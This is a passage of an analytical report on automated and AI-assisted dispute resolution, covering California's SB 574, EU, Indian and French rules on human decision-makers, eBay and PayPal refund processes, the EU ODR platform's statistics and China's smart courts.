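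The legislature shortened the arbitration rules before passing them. An earlier version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), also barred arbitrators from giving AI any task that could influence a procedural or substantive decision, and made them responsible for the whole award. The law firm Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys arbitrators* concluded that parties to California-based arbitrations would not be able to use the American Arbitration Association's AI procedure. The Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that the bill would make the procedure "virtually unusable". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), the association opposed the bill unless it was amended, and warned that such safeguards could inadvertently impede innovation.

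It is unclear whether the shorter text permits the association's procedure. The association could argue that its software only proposes a result and the arbitrator decides. A losing party could answer that working out a proposed result is "part" of deciding. The deletions don't clearly favour the association, since the Assembly committee had described the longer list as mostly synonyms for "delegate". The section also contains no penalty and no rule for vacating an award made in breach of it, so the loser would have to rely on the existing grounds for doing so.

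The wording has other gaps. It covers only generative AI, meaning systems that can produce content resembling their training data, so a classifier that picks a winner may fall outside it. It also forbids arbitrators to delegate but does not address parties who appoint a machine directly. Those parties would still face the question of whether a machine can be an arbitrator.

Federal law could also override (pre-empt) the state rule. In Bloomberg Government, Horton warned that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration risks pre-emption unless the Supreme Court rules that automation is prohibited, because existing precedent bars states from interfering with arbitration's "fundamental attributes". This is consistent with his earlier article, because a state may ban machine arbitration if the federal Act does not cover it, but the ban may conflict with the Act if courts read it more broadly than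 he does.

A rule on human arbitrators' use of AI is more open to challenge under the federal Act than a ban on machine-only arbitration, because the Act applies even on Evans's reading when a person reviews the draft and signs the award. A builder and a supplier who chose the association's procedure could argue that California is refusing to enforce their agreement according to its terms. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the bill "should not run afoul" of the Act, because it regulates how arbitrators use AI and does not stop anyone from arbitrating a claim. That distinction is reasonable for a duty of disclosure but less persuasive for a ban on a procedure that both sides requested.

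### Statutes that require a human arbitrator

Evans has to infer from old dictionaries that an arbitrator must be human, but some European countries require it by statute, so parties there can choose only among humans. Evans cites Portugal's arbitration law, which requires an arbitrator to be a natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company) with full legal capacity. Article 1023 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure contains a similar requirement. Article 1450 of the French code allows only a natural person with full exercise of his or her rights to be an arbitrator, and a company named by the parties may only organise the proceedings.

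The French rule applies only to domestic arbitration. In international cases, French law lets parties appoint a legal entity, but this does not extend to software, which is neither a human being nor a company. A 2019 French statute bars online arbitration services from relying solely on algorithmic or automated processing of personal data, even if the parties consent. Services that use any such processing must tell the parties and obtain their express consent.

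Rules that require an arbitrator to be a natural person are less clear about how much of the work that person must do, since an arbitrator who signs a machine's draft unread is still a natural person. Most countries have no explicit rule. Evans cites a survey of arbitration statutes in 11 jurisdictions that found none that clearly provided for a robot arbitrator, but a statute written before anyone proposed robot arbitrators does not prohibit them just by failing to mention them.

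### Enforcement abroad

Suppose the arbitration takes place in New York but the supplier keeps its money in Portugal. The builder would then rely on the New York Convention of 1958, under which more than 170 countries enforce each other's arbitral awards. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) identifies two arguments against an award that an AI helped draft. The supplier could claim that the award was not "made by arbitrators" (article I(2)), or that enforcing it would violate Portuguese public policy (article V(2)(b)). A human arbitrator's signature weakens the first argument but may not defeat it.

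A court may refuse to enforce an award if the procedure departed from the parties' agreement, but the supplier would find it hard to raise that objection against the builder after explicitly agreeing to use the AI. The parties cannot bargain away a public policy objection, because the court can raise it on its own. Portugal's rule that arbitrators must be natural persons does not necessarily decide the matter, since a country can require human arbitrators at home and still accept a foreign award made without them. Akin Gump advises that before parties agree to the AI procedure, they check the law wherever they may need to enforce the award.

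### Consent in European Union law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or if EU or national law authorises it. When the organisation relies on consent or contract, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

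A buyer in Lisbon could therefore agree to let software decide her refund claim, but she could not agree to make its decision final. She would keep the right to have a person review it, though this does not guarantee an independent judge, because the reviewer may work for the company.

The regulation also requires consent to be specific and freely given, and the person may withdraw it at any time. Accepting long terms of service would rarely qualify, so a platform is more likely to claim that automation is necessary for the contract. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing that exception even where a human could have made the decision. Article 22 protects individuals, so the builder and the supplier, as companies, cannot use it. It is also uncertain whether losing $80 is a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, though a decision that ends a legal claim to a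 refund arguably has a legal effect at any amount.

Article 22 can still apply when a human signs off on a decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The same reasoning might apply to an arbitrator who draws strongly on an AI's proposed award. But the case concerned a bank's use of another company's score, and the court has not applied the ruling to arbitration.

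The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system rather than the parties' agreement to use it. Akin Gump explains that the Act's "high-risk" category includes AI that helps judges to research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration. Providers of such systems must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and transparency. Those who use them must follow the provider's measures for human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs. The parties' agreement does not excuse anyone from these duties. It is less clear whether the category covers PayPal's refund procedure, since PayPal decides claims under its own terms and is not an outside arbitrator.

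These obligations are not yet in effect. Amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules for this category now start on 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Until then, an arbitration provider in the EU must comply with the GDPR and national arbitration law, but not with the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

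The Digital Services Act covers a narrower set of disputes and makes no exception for users who consent to automated decisions. Under article 20, all but the smallest online platforms must let users complain about certain decisions, such as removing a listing or suspending an account because of content that breaks the platform's rules. Qualified staff must supervise the response to the complaint, and the platform may not decide it "solely on the basis of automated means". If eBay's software removes the supplier's lamps as counterfeits, the supplier can insist on human involvement, regardless of eBay's terms of service. A buyer with a cracked lamp does not have this right under article 20, because a refund claim is not a complaint about content moderation. Users may also take a moderation dispute to a certified outside body, but that body cannot impose a binding settlement.

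### Draft rules for Indian courts

In court, a judge's authority does not come from the defendant's agreement, so lawmakers have less reason to let the parties choose a machine. On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court of India published 57 draft regulations on courts' use of AI. They would require AI to stay "strictly subservient to human judgment" and make only the human decision-maker accountable, according to *Beyond the Courtroom* on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog. On 2 July the same court condemned two company-law tribunals for treating hallucinated material as precedent, and held that AI may only aid adjudication. China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in its 2022 opinion.

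Writing on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, the lawyers Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma advise against copying the Indian draft into arbitration. A court is a single public institution, whereas in arbitration the lawyers, the arbitrators and the organisation running the case have different duties and use AI for different purposes. They nevertheless see human decision-making as common ground between courts and arbitration. The draft is better evidence of a state's duties to litigants than of the rights two companies may agree to waive.

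In the table, "mandatory" means that the parties' agreement does not remove the requirement.

| Regime | What consent permits | What stays mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Arbitration Act | An enforceable award with almost no review of the merits; doubtful for machine-only awards | The section 10 grounds for vacating and, according to Evans and Horton, a human arbitrator |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | AI assistance that stops short of delegation | The arbitrator's own decision, and disclosure before relying on AI information from outside the record |
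| Portugal, the Netherlands and French domestic arbitration | Choice of arbitrator | A human arbitrator |
| New York Convention | Enforcement abroad of an award made by the agreed procedure | The public policy of the enforcing country |
| GDPR, article 22 | A solely automated decision about an individual, with explicit consent | Human intervention on request, and the chance to give a view and contest the decision |
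| EU AI Act, high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 | Use of AI in arbitration, subject to other laws | Duties on providers and users, including human oversight |
| EU Digital Services Act, article 20 | No waiver of human involvement | Supervision by qualified staff when a platform decides a moderation complaint |
| India's draft court regulations | No transfer of the decision to AI | Human judgment and accountability |

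## Dispute records from eBay, PayPal and other platforms

When an eBay seller loses a refund claim, eBay takes the refund from the seller's account, so the seller cannot refuse to pay until a court orders it. Marketplaces therefore seldom need the law on enforcing awards, and eBay has closed disputes this way for about twenty years. It is harder to work out how often software decided those disputes, and whether the losers accepted the result or had no way to resist it.

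### From human mediators to 60 million disputes

eBay started with people. In 1999, as Rule recounts, Ethan Katsh of the University of Massachusetts Amherst began a trial with eBay to resolve disputes between buyers and sellers. Only a link on an obscure help page pointed to it, but cases flooded in. The trial grew into a company, SquareTrade, whose mediators resolved several million eBay disputes over the next eight years. Those disputes concerned feedback, the public ratings that buyers and sellers give each other. An outside company could not deal with many of the other kinds, so in 2003 eBay took the work in-house and hired Rule.

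By 2010, Rule put the caseload at more than 60 million disputes a year. About 1% of purchases led to a problem, and the average amount at stake was $100. A staff of 1,000 mediators would have had 60,000 cases each, which would have left about two minutes per case.

His figure of 90% "resolved entirely by software" leaves about 6 million disputes a year for people to resolve. But most of the 60 million ended amicably. If that means more than half ended in agreement, software imposed a result in fewer than 30 million, and possibly far fewer. Some of those would be unpaid-item cases, in which the seller chooses to give the buyer a strike and the software records it.

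### A refund claim, step by step

Suppose the buyer of the $80 lamp had bought it on eBay. The system that Rule's team built began by diagnosing the problem. Most complaints about items were that nothing had arrived or that the item differed from its description. The buyer chose one of these on a form and then answered narrower questions, such as whether the item was broken, counterfeit or the wrong colour. Some complaints went no further. For example, if the lamp had not come after four days, eBay could tell the buyer that parcels from that seller's area took seven days on average, which gave the buyer a reason to wait. At this stage the software only guides the buyer, although the category the buyer picks affects which rules apply later.

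The two sides then negotiated through eBay's website, and software still did not decide the outcome. Rule's data suggested that the first message set the tone for the rest, and the buyer was usually the angry one. The software therefore wrote the buyer's first message from the options the buyer had ticked. The buyer could not add free text, though the seller could write freely.

Software begins to decide disputes when there is evidence it can process. According to eBay's *Help a buyer with an item they didn’t receive*, a buyer whose item never arrives gets a refund unless the seller can provide tracking information showing delivery. eBay states on its Irish site that if tracking then shows the parcel reached the buyer's postcode, both sides get an email and the request closes automatically within 24 hours unless the buyer asks eBay to step in. This is small-scale adjudication, because the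 software applies a rule about delivered parcels to a fact the carrier recorded. The carrier's scan can still mislead, for example if a thief took the parcel from the doorstep.

No scan can show whether a lampshade was cracked before it left the shop. In claims like that, software moved the case forward and staff decided the outcome. Rule's slides show a case-management tool that started the next step when the buyer or seller acted online, or when an employee acted. An undated page on eBay's Canadian site also leaves the decision to customer support, and warns sellers that the decision may go in the buyer's favour if they do not respond.

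If the buyer wins, eBay refunds the price and original postage, and makes the seller reimburse eBay. The loser has 30 days to appeal with new information. For buyers, eBay's examples include a police report or proof that the parcel went to the wrong address. According to eBay's *Appeal the outcome of a case as a seller*, a final decision normally follows within 48 hours. eBay's promise that "we'll review the case" doesn't specify whether a person will do so.

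eBay sent one type of dispute to outsiders. Car sellers complained that some buyers threatened them with bad ratings to extract money, and judging those cases took knowledge of car repair. Three outside organisations heard them for a $130 filing fee, using written guidelines. eBay assigned the cases in rotation because of what had happened with disputes over internet domain names. There, complainants could choose the provider, and the cases went to whichever one seemed most favourable to complainants.

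### Control of the money and the account

eBay secures the money before any dispute exists. Sellers on eBay's Irish site must keep a valid payment method on file and authorise the company to charge it automatically, including for refunds under its Money Back Guarantee. eBay can also delay paying a seller. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5315072*, a decision about a Mr H, eBay explained that it usually holds sale proceeds so that the money is available if a buyer opens a case. Mr H had needed his to repair his car.

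The same control lets eBay enforce decisions made by others. If a buyer disputes the payment with a bank instead of eBay, the bank decides, and eBay may hold the seller's funds for up to 90 days and recover the refund from the seller (eBay, 2023). A seller who emptied the balance and cancelled the card would risk losing the account and the ratings that bring in customers.

Users consent to these arrangements by joining. Anyone who opens a PayPal account agrees to its buyer and seller protection programmes. eBay can also change its terms for existing members. Liz Morton, who writes about eBay on the trade site Value Added Resource, reports in *eBay User Agreement Update June 2026* (2026) that eBay posted new terms on 26 May 2026, including changes to its arbitration clause, and applied them to existing users from 28 June. Sellers who disliked the new terms had about a month to decide whether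 to leave.

British sellers may also be unable to get eBay's decisions reviewed by the Financial Ombudsman Service. eBay operates through two entities in Britain, a regulated one that handles payments and an unregulated one that runs the marketplace and decides claims. When Miss C, the seller who lost both her item and her money, complained to the ombudsman, it therefore had no power to review the refund decision. In another case, *DRN 5849186*, a Ms T had sold a trailer. The ombudsman agreed that it seemed to count as a vehicle, which the guarantee excludes, but could not say whether the marketplace's decision was fair, even though eBay had apparently misapplied its own rules.

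### A European platform that traders could ignore

From February 2016 the European Commission ran a dispute website where a consumer with a complaint about an online purchase could ask the trader to agree on an approved dispute body, which would then handle the case. The trader did not have to answer. If the two sides had not agreed within 30 days, the website closed the complaint automatically.

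The website had received 20.9 million visits by the end of 2022. The European Commission's *On the application of Directive 2013/11/EU* (2023) gives the number of complaints and their outcomes. The percentages in the table are calculated from its counts.

| Year | Complaints | Referred to a dispute body | Share referred | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20,176 | 406 | 2.0% | 112 |
| 2017 | 32,559 | 597 | 1.8% | 249 |
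| 2018 | 44,979 | 860 | 1.9% | 396 |
| 2019 | 31,694 | 598 | 1.9% | 294 |
| 2020 | 17,461 | 429 | 2.5% | 163 |
| 2021 | 13,246 | 400 | 3.0% | 169 |
| 2022 | 17,012 | 318 | 1.9% | 107 |
| Total | 177,127 | 3,608 | 2.0% | 1,490 |

That is one outcome for every 14,000 visits. Traders left 80 to 85% of complaints unanswered. For 2020, the European Commission's *Functioning of the European ODR Platform* (2021) reports that 89% of complaints closed automatically, traders refused 6%, consumers withdrew 4%, and 1% reached a dispute body. The later report puts the share that reached a dispute body at 2.5%.

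Every complaint came from a consumer who was willing to use the procedure, so the 2% mostly reflects how many traders were willing to use it. On eBay the equivalent figure is close to 100%, because sellers must accept the guarantee to sell there. Distrust of machine decisions had nothing to do with the European website's low uptake, because the website didn't offer them. A procedure that respondents are free to ignore can fail even when people would make the decisions.

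Other factors also kept the numbers down. Some traders settled elsewhere. In a 2020 survey of consumers who had used the website, 20% said their dispute had been resolved, on or off the website, and another 19% were still talking to the trader. The European Commission mainly blames the growth of large marketplaces, which built their own dispute systems. It also matters who approaches the trader. When consumers go directly to a dispute body, on average 10% or fewer of traders refuse in most member states. Some countries require traders to take part, which probably explains some of the difference.

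The Commission redesigned the website, rewrote its notifications and tested different messages, but concluded that no design or technical change would guarantee more replies. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), the website stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed that July.

### What buyers did after losing

Buyers' behaviour after a dispute may be a better sign of acceptance than uptake. Rule's *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* studied their later spending. His team took hundreds of thousands of accounts active in a particular month and separated the buyers who filed a dispute that month from those who did not. For each account, they divided the buyer's total payments in the three months afterwards by the total in the three months before. A ratio of 110% means spending rose by a tenth.

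Spending rose among both winners and losers, although the team had expected it to fall among losers. Buyers who filed a dispute increased their spending by about 14% on average, compared with 8% for those who filed none. The increase was largest among buyers who reached an amicable settlement, at about 17%, compared with 14% for those who won their claims outright. Losers increased their spending less than winners did, but more than buyers who had no dispute.

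When a dispute took longer than six weeks, however, the buyer's ratio fell below that of buyers who had not filed one. These accounts made up less than 1% of the total. Rule thinks that buyers value their time more than the small sums at stake, and customers had already told eBay that they would rather lose quickly than wait. The benefit was largest after a buyer's first dispute, and it disappeared if the buyer went to a credit card issuer instead of the site's own process.

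Rule describes the comparison as a backward-looking A/B test, but buyers weren't randomly assigned to have disputes, so those who had them may have been different to begin with. Someone who is starting to use eBay more will make more purchases that month, so one is more likely to go wrong, and would probably have spent more afterwards even without a dispute. This could also explain the larger effect of first disputes, since many of those buyers may have been new customers. Rule found the same pattern among buyers who spent $100 a month and those who spent over $1,000, but this doesn't remove the problem, because a small spender's purchases can be growing as fast as a large spender's.

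An average can also hide the people who leave. Suppose 100 losing buyers had each spent $100. If 20 of them quit and the other 80 each spend $140, the group's ratio is 112%, which looks like a success.

Rule trusted spending more than surveys because customers who swore they would never return were sometimes back two days later. He also needed figures that would persuade executives to pay for his systems. The company's surveys had found that people who lost disputes tended to be dissatisfied, but they could be dissatisfied and still keep buying. A company may care only that customers come back, but anyone asking whether they accept its authority also needs to know why. A buyer may return because the process seemed fair or because no other site has the same selection.

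The study is reasonable evidence that losing a small claim quickly does not drive most buyers away. It does not separate decisions made by software from those made by staff, so it cannot show how buyers feel about losing to a machine. It also leaves out sellers, who often pay when the buyer wins.

### Appeals and reversals

Rule gives appeal figures only for unpaid-item strikes. Software handled millions of these cases a year, and only a few thousand appeals reached an employee. eBay granted first appeals automatically, and these made up 98% of all appeals. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, buyers filed about 150,000 appeals a year and won at least 147,000, nearly all without review.

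Rule gives no appeal or reversal rate for refund claims. Such a rate would be more useful, because refund claims require someone to judge who is right. Complaints to outside bodies are a poor substitute. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Half yearly complaints data H2 2025* lists 1,915 new cases about PayPal UK and 264 about eBay's British payments company between July 2025 and March 2026. These figures cover complaints of every kind, and the service can't review decisions on refund claims made by eBay's marketplace. The small sums involved also discourage many people who lose a claim from complaining.

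### Whether the rules favour buyers

Sellers complain that eBay's rules favour buyers, and several of the rules do. When a buyer claims that a parcel never arrived, the seller has to prove it was delivered. The buyer also chooses whether to claim through eBay's guarantee, PayPal's protection or a card chargeback, though only one at a time, and the seller has to respond there.

A seller can find the burden of proof hard to meet even when the buyer still has the goods. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5008833*, Mr S sold a phone and the buyer kept it. eBay's payments company rejected the suggestion that it should treat him as if its seller protection policy covered him, saying there was no clear evidence that the buyer lacked a valid reason for wanting to return the phone. To provide that evidence, Mr S would have had to show the phone's condition after it left his possession.

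Rule's defence is that sellers start with the advantage because they are repeat players with more resources and can gain by stalling. He thinks a fair system has to compensate for this. That makes sense for a shop that sells hundreds of lamps a month and can include the cost of tracking and occasional refunds in its prices. It makes less sense for someone selling a single used phone, who may know less about the system than the buyer.

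eBay has given some ground. As Morton, in *eBay Rolls Out "For Parts, Not Working" Changes*, reports, eBay promised new protection in 2025 for people who sell broken items for parts. Buyers of these items would have three days to claim that one was not as described, and would have to supply detailed photographs. They could no longer return one because they had changed their minds.

In some cases eBay pays for the loss itself. Morton (2026) reports in *eBay Focuses On Shipping “Protection Economics” As Transaction Losses Rise* that eBay's transaction losses rose from $86 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $133 million a year later. eBay attributed this partly to the cost of protecting customers in its shipping programmes. Under one British programme, an eligible seller generally keeps the sale price if the carrier loses or damages the parcel. When eBay also refunds the buyer, neither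 side has much reason to object. Rule had noticed that a company can raise satisfaction for a while by paying more claims or blaming nobody. So some users may appear to accept eBay's decisions only because eBay covered the loss.

### Newer AI in eBay's claims process

In autumn 2026, eBay began replacing its return form with an AI assistant that asks questions and suggests answers. The assistant belongs to the diagnosis stage, where software is only supposed to guide. Morton (2026), in *eBay's New AI Return Assistant Steers INAD Claims Toward Buyer Remorse* (INAD means "item not as described"), describes a buyer who ordered a men's jacket and received a women's jacket of a different model. The buyer chose "not as described", but none of the assistant's follow-up options matched the problem, so the buyer picked the closest one, which was about fit. The seller had listed the jacket without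 returns and refused to take it back, and eBay closed the case in the seller's favour.

The buyer then tested the assistant on another purchase and posted screenshots. After the buyer selected "The item isn't as described", the suggested reasons included "No longer need it", which does not normally qualify for the guarantee. Other users found that if a buyer could not or would not upload photographs, the assistant offered a button to continue under the seller's own return policy. One user who used the button found that the reason listed for the return was now "No longer needed", which would let a seller who does not accept returns refuse it.

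These forum posts cover only a few purchases, so they cannot show how often the assistant misclassifies a claim, but they do show how software can determine the result without formally deciding anything. If the lamp buyer's complaint is recorded as a change of mind, it no longer matters whether the shade was cracked, and even a careful employee who decides the case may never see the photograph. Rule's older form also limited buyers to fixed options, but eBay's staff had written and tested those in advance. The new assistant apparently generates its suggestions from each listing, which makes it harder to check them all beforehand.

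Users who want to contest automated enforcement may learn little about how it works. In *eBay Expands Automated Monitoring, AI Training Disclosures In Global Privacy Policy Update*, Morton (2026) examined a privacy policy due to take effect on 26 November 2026. The policy covers automated review of listings, messages and other content, with human review "where appropriate", and lets eBay limit what it reveals about its detection and enforcement systems. Morton notes that the new wording may describe tools eBay already uses. Earlier in the year, Germany's Federal Network Agency raised concerns about whether eBay explained removals and account restrictions well enough for users to appeal.

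PayPal's refund terms give even less detail. A buyer who sends a photograph of the cracked lamp can't tell from the terms whether a person will look at it.

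## Court records from China's smart courts

"Smart courts" is the official name for China's programme to digitise and automate its courts. Reports on it often conflate courts that hold proceedings online, tools that advise or check judges, and software that drafts judgments. A human judge makes the ruling in all three, but the software's influence varies a great deal. Unlike a PayPal customer, a party who loses in a Chinese court knows that a human judge is responsible for the decision, but not how much software shaped it.

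The courts had practical reasons to automate. According to *China's E-Justice Revolution* (2021), they took 613,000 cases in 1978 and 16.7 million in 2015. The number of judges only about tripled between 1981 and 2015, and it began to fall in 2017.

### Hearings on a website

The Hangzhou Internet Court opened in 2017 and hears disputes that arise online, such as those over purchases and copyright. It is a court of first instance, so appeals go to a different court. Beijing and Guangzhou opened similar courts in 2018.

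Suppose the buyer of the cracked lamp had used Taobao, a marketplace that Alibaba owns. *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?* (Papagianneas, 2024) describes how her case would proceed. She confirms her identity through Alipay, a payment service linked to Alibaba, and files the claim on a structured form, which the court says takes five minutes. Software generates the legal documents and sends them by email or text message. At the hearing, the judge and both sides join by video, look at the evidence on the same website and argue about it, and the judge then decides the case. Speech-recognition software writes the transcript.

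Blockchain evidence can make small claims affordable. According to *China's E-Justice Revolution*, paying a notary to certify a web page can easily cost as much as the award in a 4,000-yuan (about $560) case. Registering the page with a court-approved blockchain service costs about 1 yuan. The service stores a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change. But Chinese courts considered such evidence in only about 400 cases between June 2018 and December 2019. The fingerprint also can't show whether a photograph was misleading when the buyer uploaded it.

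Alibaba helped design and run the Hangzhou court, and supplies its identity checks and evidence storage. Papagianneas cites criticism that this creates a serious conflict of interest, because the court hears disputes about sales on Alibaba's marketplaces. The arrangement is still less one-sided than eBay's guarantee, where eBay itself decides claims about sales on its marketplace.

### The story of the AI judge

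In 2019, officials showed reporters an avatar in black robes at the Hangzhou court. In a pretrial meeting, the avatar asked whether the defendant objected to the plaintiff's blockchain evidence, according to *Chinese Digital Courts*, an AFP report in Courthouse News. Officials said human judges monitor the proceedings and make the major rulings. The avatar could still affect a case, since a party who fails to object may lose a good argument, but asking routine questions is far from deciding who wins.

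Later accounts credit the avatar with more power. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) says a "Robojudge" in Hangzhou can decide e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes. It cites another law review article, not the court. Its list closely matches AFP's list of the disputes the Hangzhou court handles, so someone may have mistaken the court's caseload for the avatar's. *China's E-Justice Revolution* calls reports that AI is replacing human judges in China "overstatements and quite misleading".

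Official language can encourage the mistaken belief that AI decides cases. Chen reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that, according to the Supreme People's Court, AI has a role in every verdict. That could be true even if the software only found earlier cases for the judge to read.

A similar story spread about Estonia. In March 2019, *Wired* reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000. Journalists and legal scholars repeated the report for years, often as if the system already existed. In February 2022, the ministry denied that it was developing an AI judge or had ever had such a project. It was looking at ways to automate procedural steps, including in its fast-track procedure for undisputed debts. Both stories began with real plans to automate court work, and checking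 with the court or the ministry would have shown who makes the ruling.

### Tools that advise and check judges

Similar-case tools influence judgments more than the avatar does. The Supreme People's Court offers courts a system called Faxin. Papagianneas describes its second version, which reads the digital case file and summarizes the facts, the legal relationships and the points in dispute. It then finds earlier cases and ranks them by authority, with the Supreme People's Court's "guiding cases" at the top. It also suggests articles of law and shows how each has changed over time. The judge corrects the summary where necessary and decides the case.

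Other software compares the judge's draft with earlier judgments. The Diplomat (2019) described an "abnormal judgment warning" that some courts were trying to develop. The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), which draws on fieldwork, describes working systems that warn when a draft departs from prior rulings or administrative guidelines. Some also propose a correction. Judges must search for similar cases before they rule, and court authorities, not the law, often define what counts as similar.

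Suppose the judge in the lamp case wants to award a full refund, but 90 of the 100 cases that the software treats as similar ended in a partial one. A warning might alert her to a rule she had missed, or it might be wrong, for instance if those 90 buyers kept lamps that still worked. She can keep her decision either way, but doing so now takes more effort than following the majority.

The warning may also go to her superiors. The high court of Jiangxi province built a platform that screens new cases and flags those in certain sensitive or difficult categories for a court leader, who must then choose a response on the platform. Papagianneas thinks the options probably include reading the file, asking the judge to reconsider and sending the case to the court's adjudication committee, a group of senior judges. A person therefore still makes the final decision, but the person with the most influence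 over it may not have heard the parties. The city of Yibin has a similar platform. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, each court there can choose which kinds of cases trigger a warning to a higher court, where a person decides what to do.

The Jiangxi platform also monitors court leaders by recording every measure they take. This could protect litigants, because if everyone uses the platform, a leader can no longer help a friend with an unrecorded phone call. But in its own report, the court admits that some local courts did not use the platform diligently. It also admits that trial judges were reluctant to object when an appeal court changed their rulings, and that appeal judges disliked such objections.

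Court officials wrote these accounts for other officials, and the judiciary selected them as models for other courts. Papagianneas therefore treats them as evidence of how the courts want the platforms to work, and makes no claim about their effect on judges' behaviour.

### Software that drafts judgments

In June 2024, Shenzhen's courts introduced a drafting system in which the judge decides first and an AI model supplies the reasons. According to Xinhua, it cuts the time to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes, and judges had used it in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases by late 2024. Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, says the judge makes the ruling.

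Liu and Li argue that deciding first may reinforce what a judge already believes. A judge who leans towards the seller without being sure why gets back several fluent paragraphs in the seller's favour, and may then feel surer than the evidence justifies. If she had to write the reasons herself, she might have noticed that her position was weak. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence for this effect.

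The software can also influence a judge before she forms an initial view. Fu Luqi, a senior judge in Shenzhen, told Xinhua that during hearings the system identified key issues and prompted her to ask more pointed questions. In one complex case it found inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, and she resolved a long-running dispute in a single hearing. That is a benefit, but the judge's "initial" decision may already depend on which problems the software noticed.

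The productivity figures are impressive but hard to interpret. Shenzhen's courts concluded 87,000 civil and commercial cases from July to September 2024, 31% more than a year earlier. The average judge finished 49 a month, up from 33, an increase of 48.5%. Output per judge grew faster than total output because the total was divided among fewer judges, about 590 in 2024 compared with about 670 the year before, based on Xinhua's numbers. Part of the increase per judge therefore comes from a reduction in judges or a change in how the courts counted them.

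The annual figures also conflict. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that cases per judge rose by 249 to 744 in 2025, which implies 495 in 2024, but Xinhua had put the annual load at nearly 600. From a base of 600, the increase would be about 24% instead of 50%. Handling more cases in a year is also different from handling each one faster, and neither figure measures whether the judgments were right. Even so, the city's court announced that dozens of other cities would adopt the system.

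Other courts have published even less on quality. Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings* reports that in late 2023 the intermediate court in Suzhou tested software that drafts judgments in loan, labour and housing-lease disputes, with a claimed accuracy of 70%. That could mean that judges agreed with the outcome of 70 drafts in 100, which would make the software unreliable for deciding cases, or that 70% of the text needed no editing, in which case it could still be useful for drafting.

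National adoption figures need similar care. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) cites a 2023 annual report on court technology that found 98% of Chinese courts used generative AI. That is hard to reconcile with Suzhou's test, which needed approval from the provincial high court that same year and made national news. The 98% probably includes courts using simpler programs that fill in templates.

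### What litigants can refuse

Under Chinese rules, courts ask for a defendant's consent to online proceedings, even though she has no say in being sued. As Papagianneas explains the Supreme People's Court's Online Litigation Rules of 2021, a court must first tell the parties how online litigation works, its legal consequences, and their rights and duties. A party who applies to litigate online counts as consenting. Consenting to one step, such as filing online, doesn't count as consenting to the rest. Parties can change their minds partway through, although the court may review the request.

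If the lamp buyer wants a video hearing and the seller wants to appear in person, the buyer can take part online and the seller can come to the courthouse. Neither can veto the other's choice, whereas either party can under the American Arbitration Association's AI procedure. The Chinese rules do better than most terms of service on information, alternatives, scope and withdrawal. They are weaker on pressure, because the court that asks for consent will also decide the case. Under the separate rules for online mediation, courts are to guide parties towards the online option.

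This consent covers only where and how the parties meet. A seller who insists on a physical courtroom may still get a judgment that a language model helped to write. Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinion on judicial AI (*最高人民法院关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*) bars AI from replacing the judge and gives all users the right to decline its help or stop using it. The Chinese text refers to "users of all kinds" (各类用户) and to leaving an "interaction" (交互) with an AI product. Those words fit a litigant who closes a chatbot on the court's website much better than a defendant whose judge uses a drafting tool, since the defendant is not interacting with the tool. The opinion is also judicial policy, not a statute. Ferrari and colleagues likewise find it unclear whether litigants can opt out of AI or object to it.

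Even judges may have less freedom than article 5 appears to give them. The same article allows courts to use AI results as a reference when supervising judges, and article 10 encourages software that warns of deviating judgments. A judge may be free to ignore a draft, but she can hardly opt out of a system that her superiors use to monitor her. The search for similar cases is also mandatory.

### Testing the speed and appeal figures

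By late 2019, the three internet courts had accepted 118,764 cases and concluded 88,401, according to Supreme People's Court figures in the AFP report. The court's white paper from that December, *Chinese Courts and Internet Judiciary*, gives an average duration of about 38 days across all three courts, roughly half that of traditional proceedings. Writers sometimes wrongly attribute this figure to Hangzhou alone. According to the white paper, the parties accepted the first-instance result in 98% of cases.

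The 38-day average probably underestimates how long a new case would take. About 30,000 cases, a quarter of those accepted, were still open. If the average covers only concluded cases, as such averages usually do, it leaves out the slow ones among them. This matters most for young courts, and two of the three had been open for little more than a year. Many online disputes are also simple and come with complete records of the order, payment and delivery.

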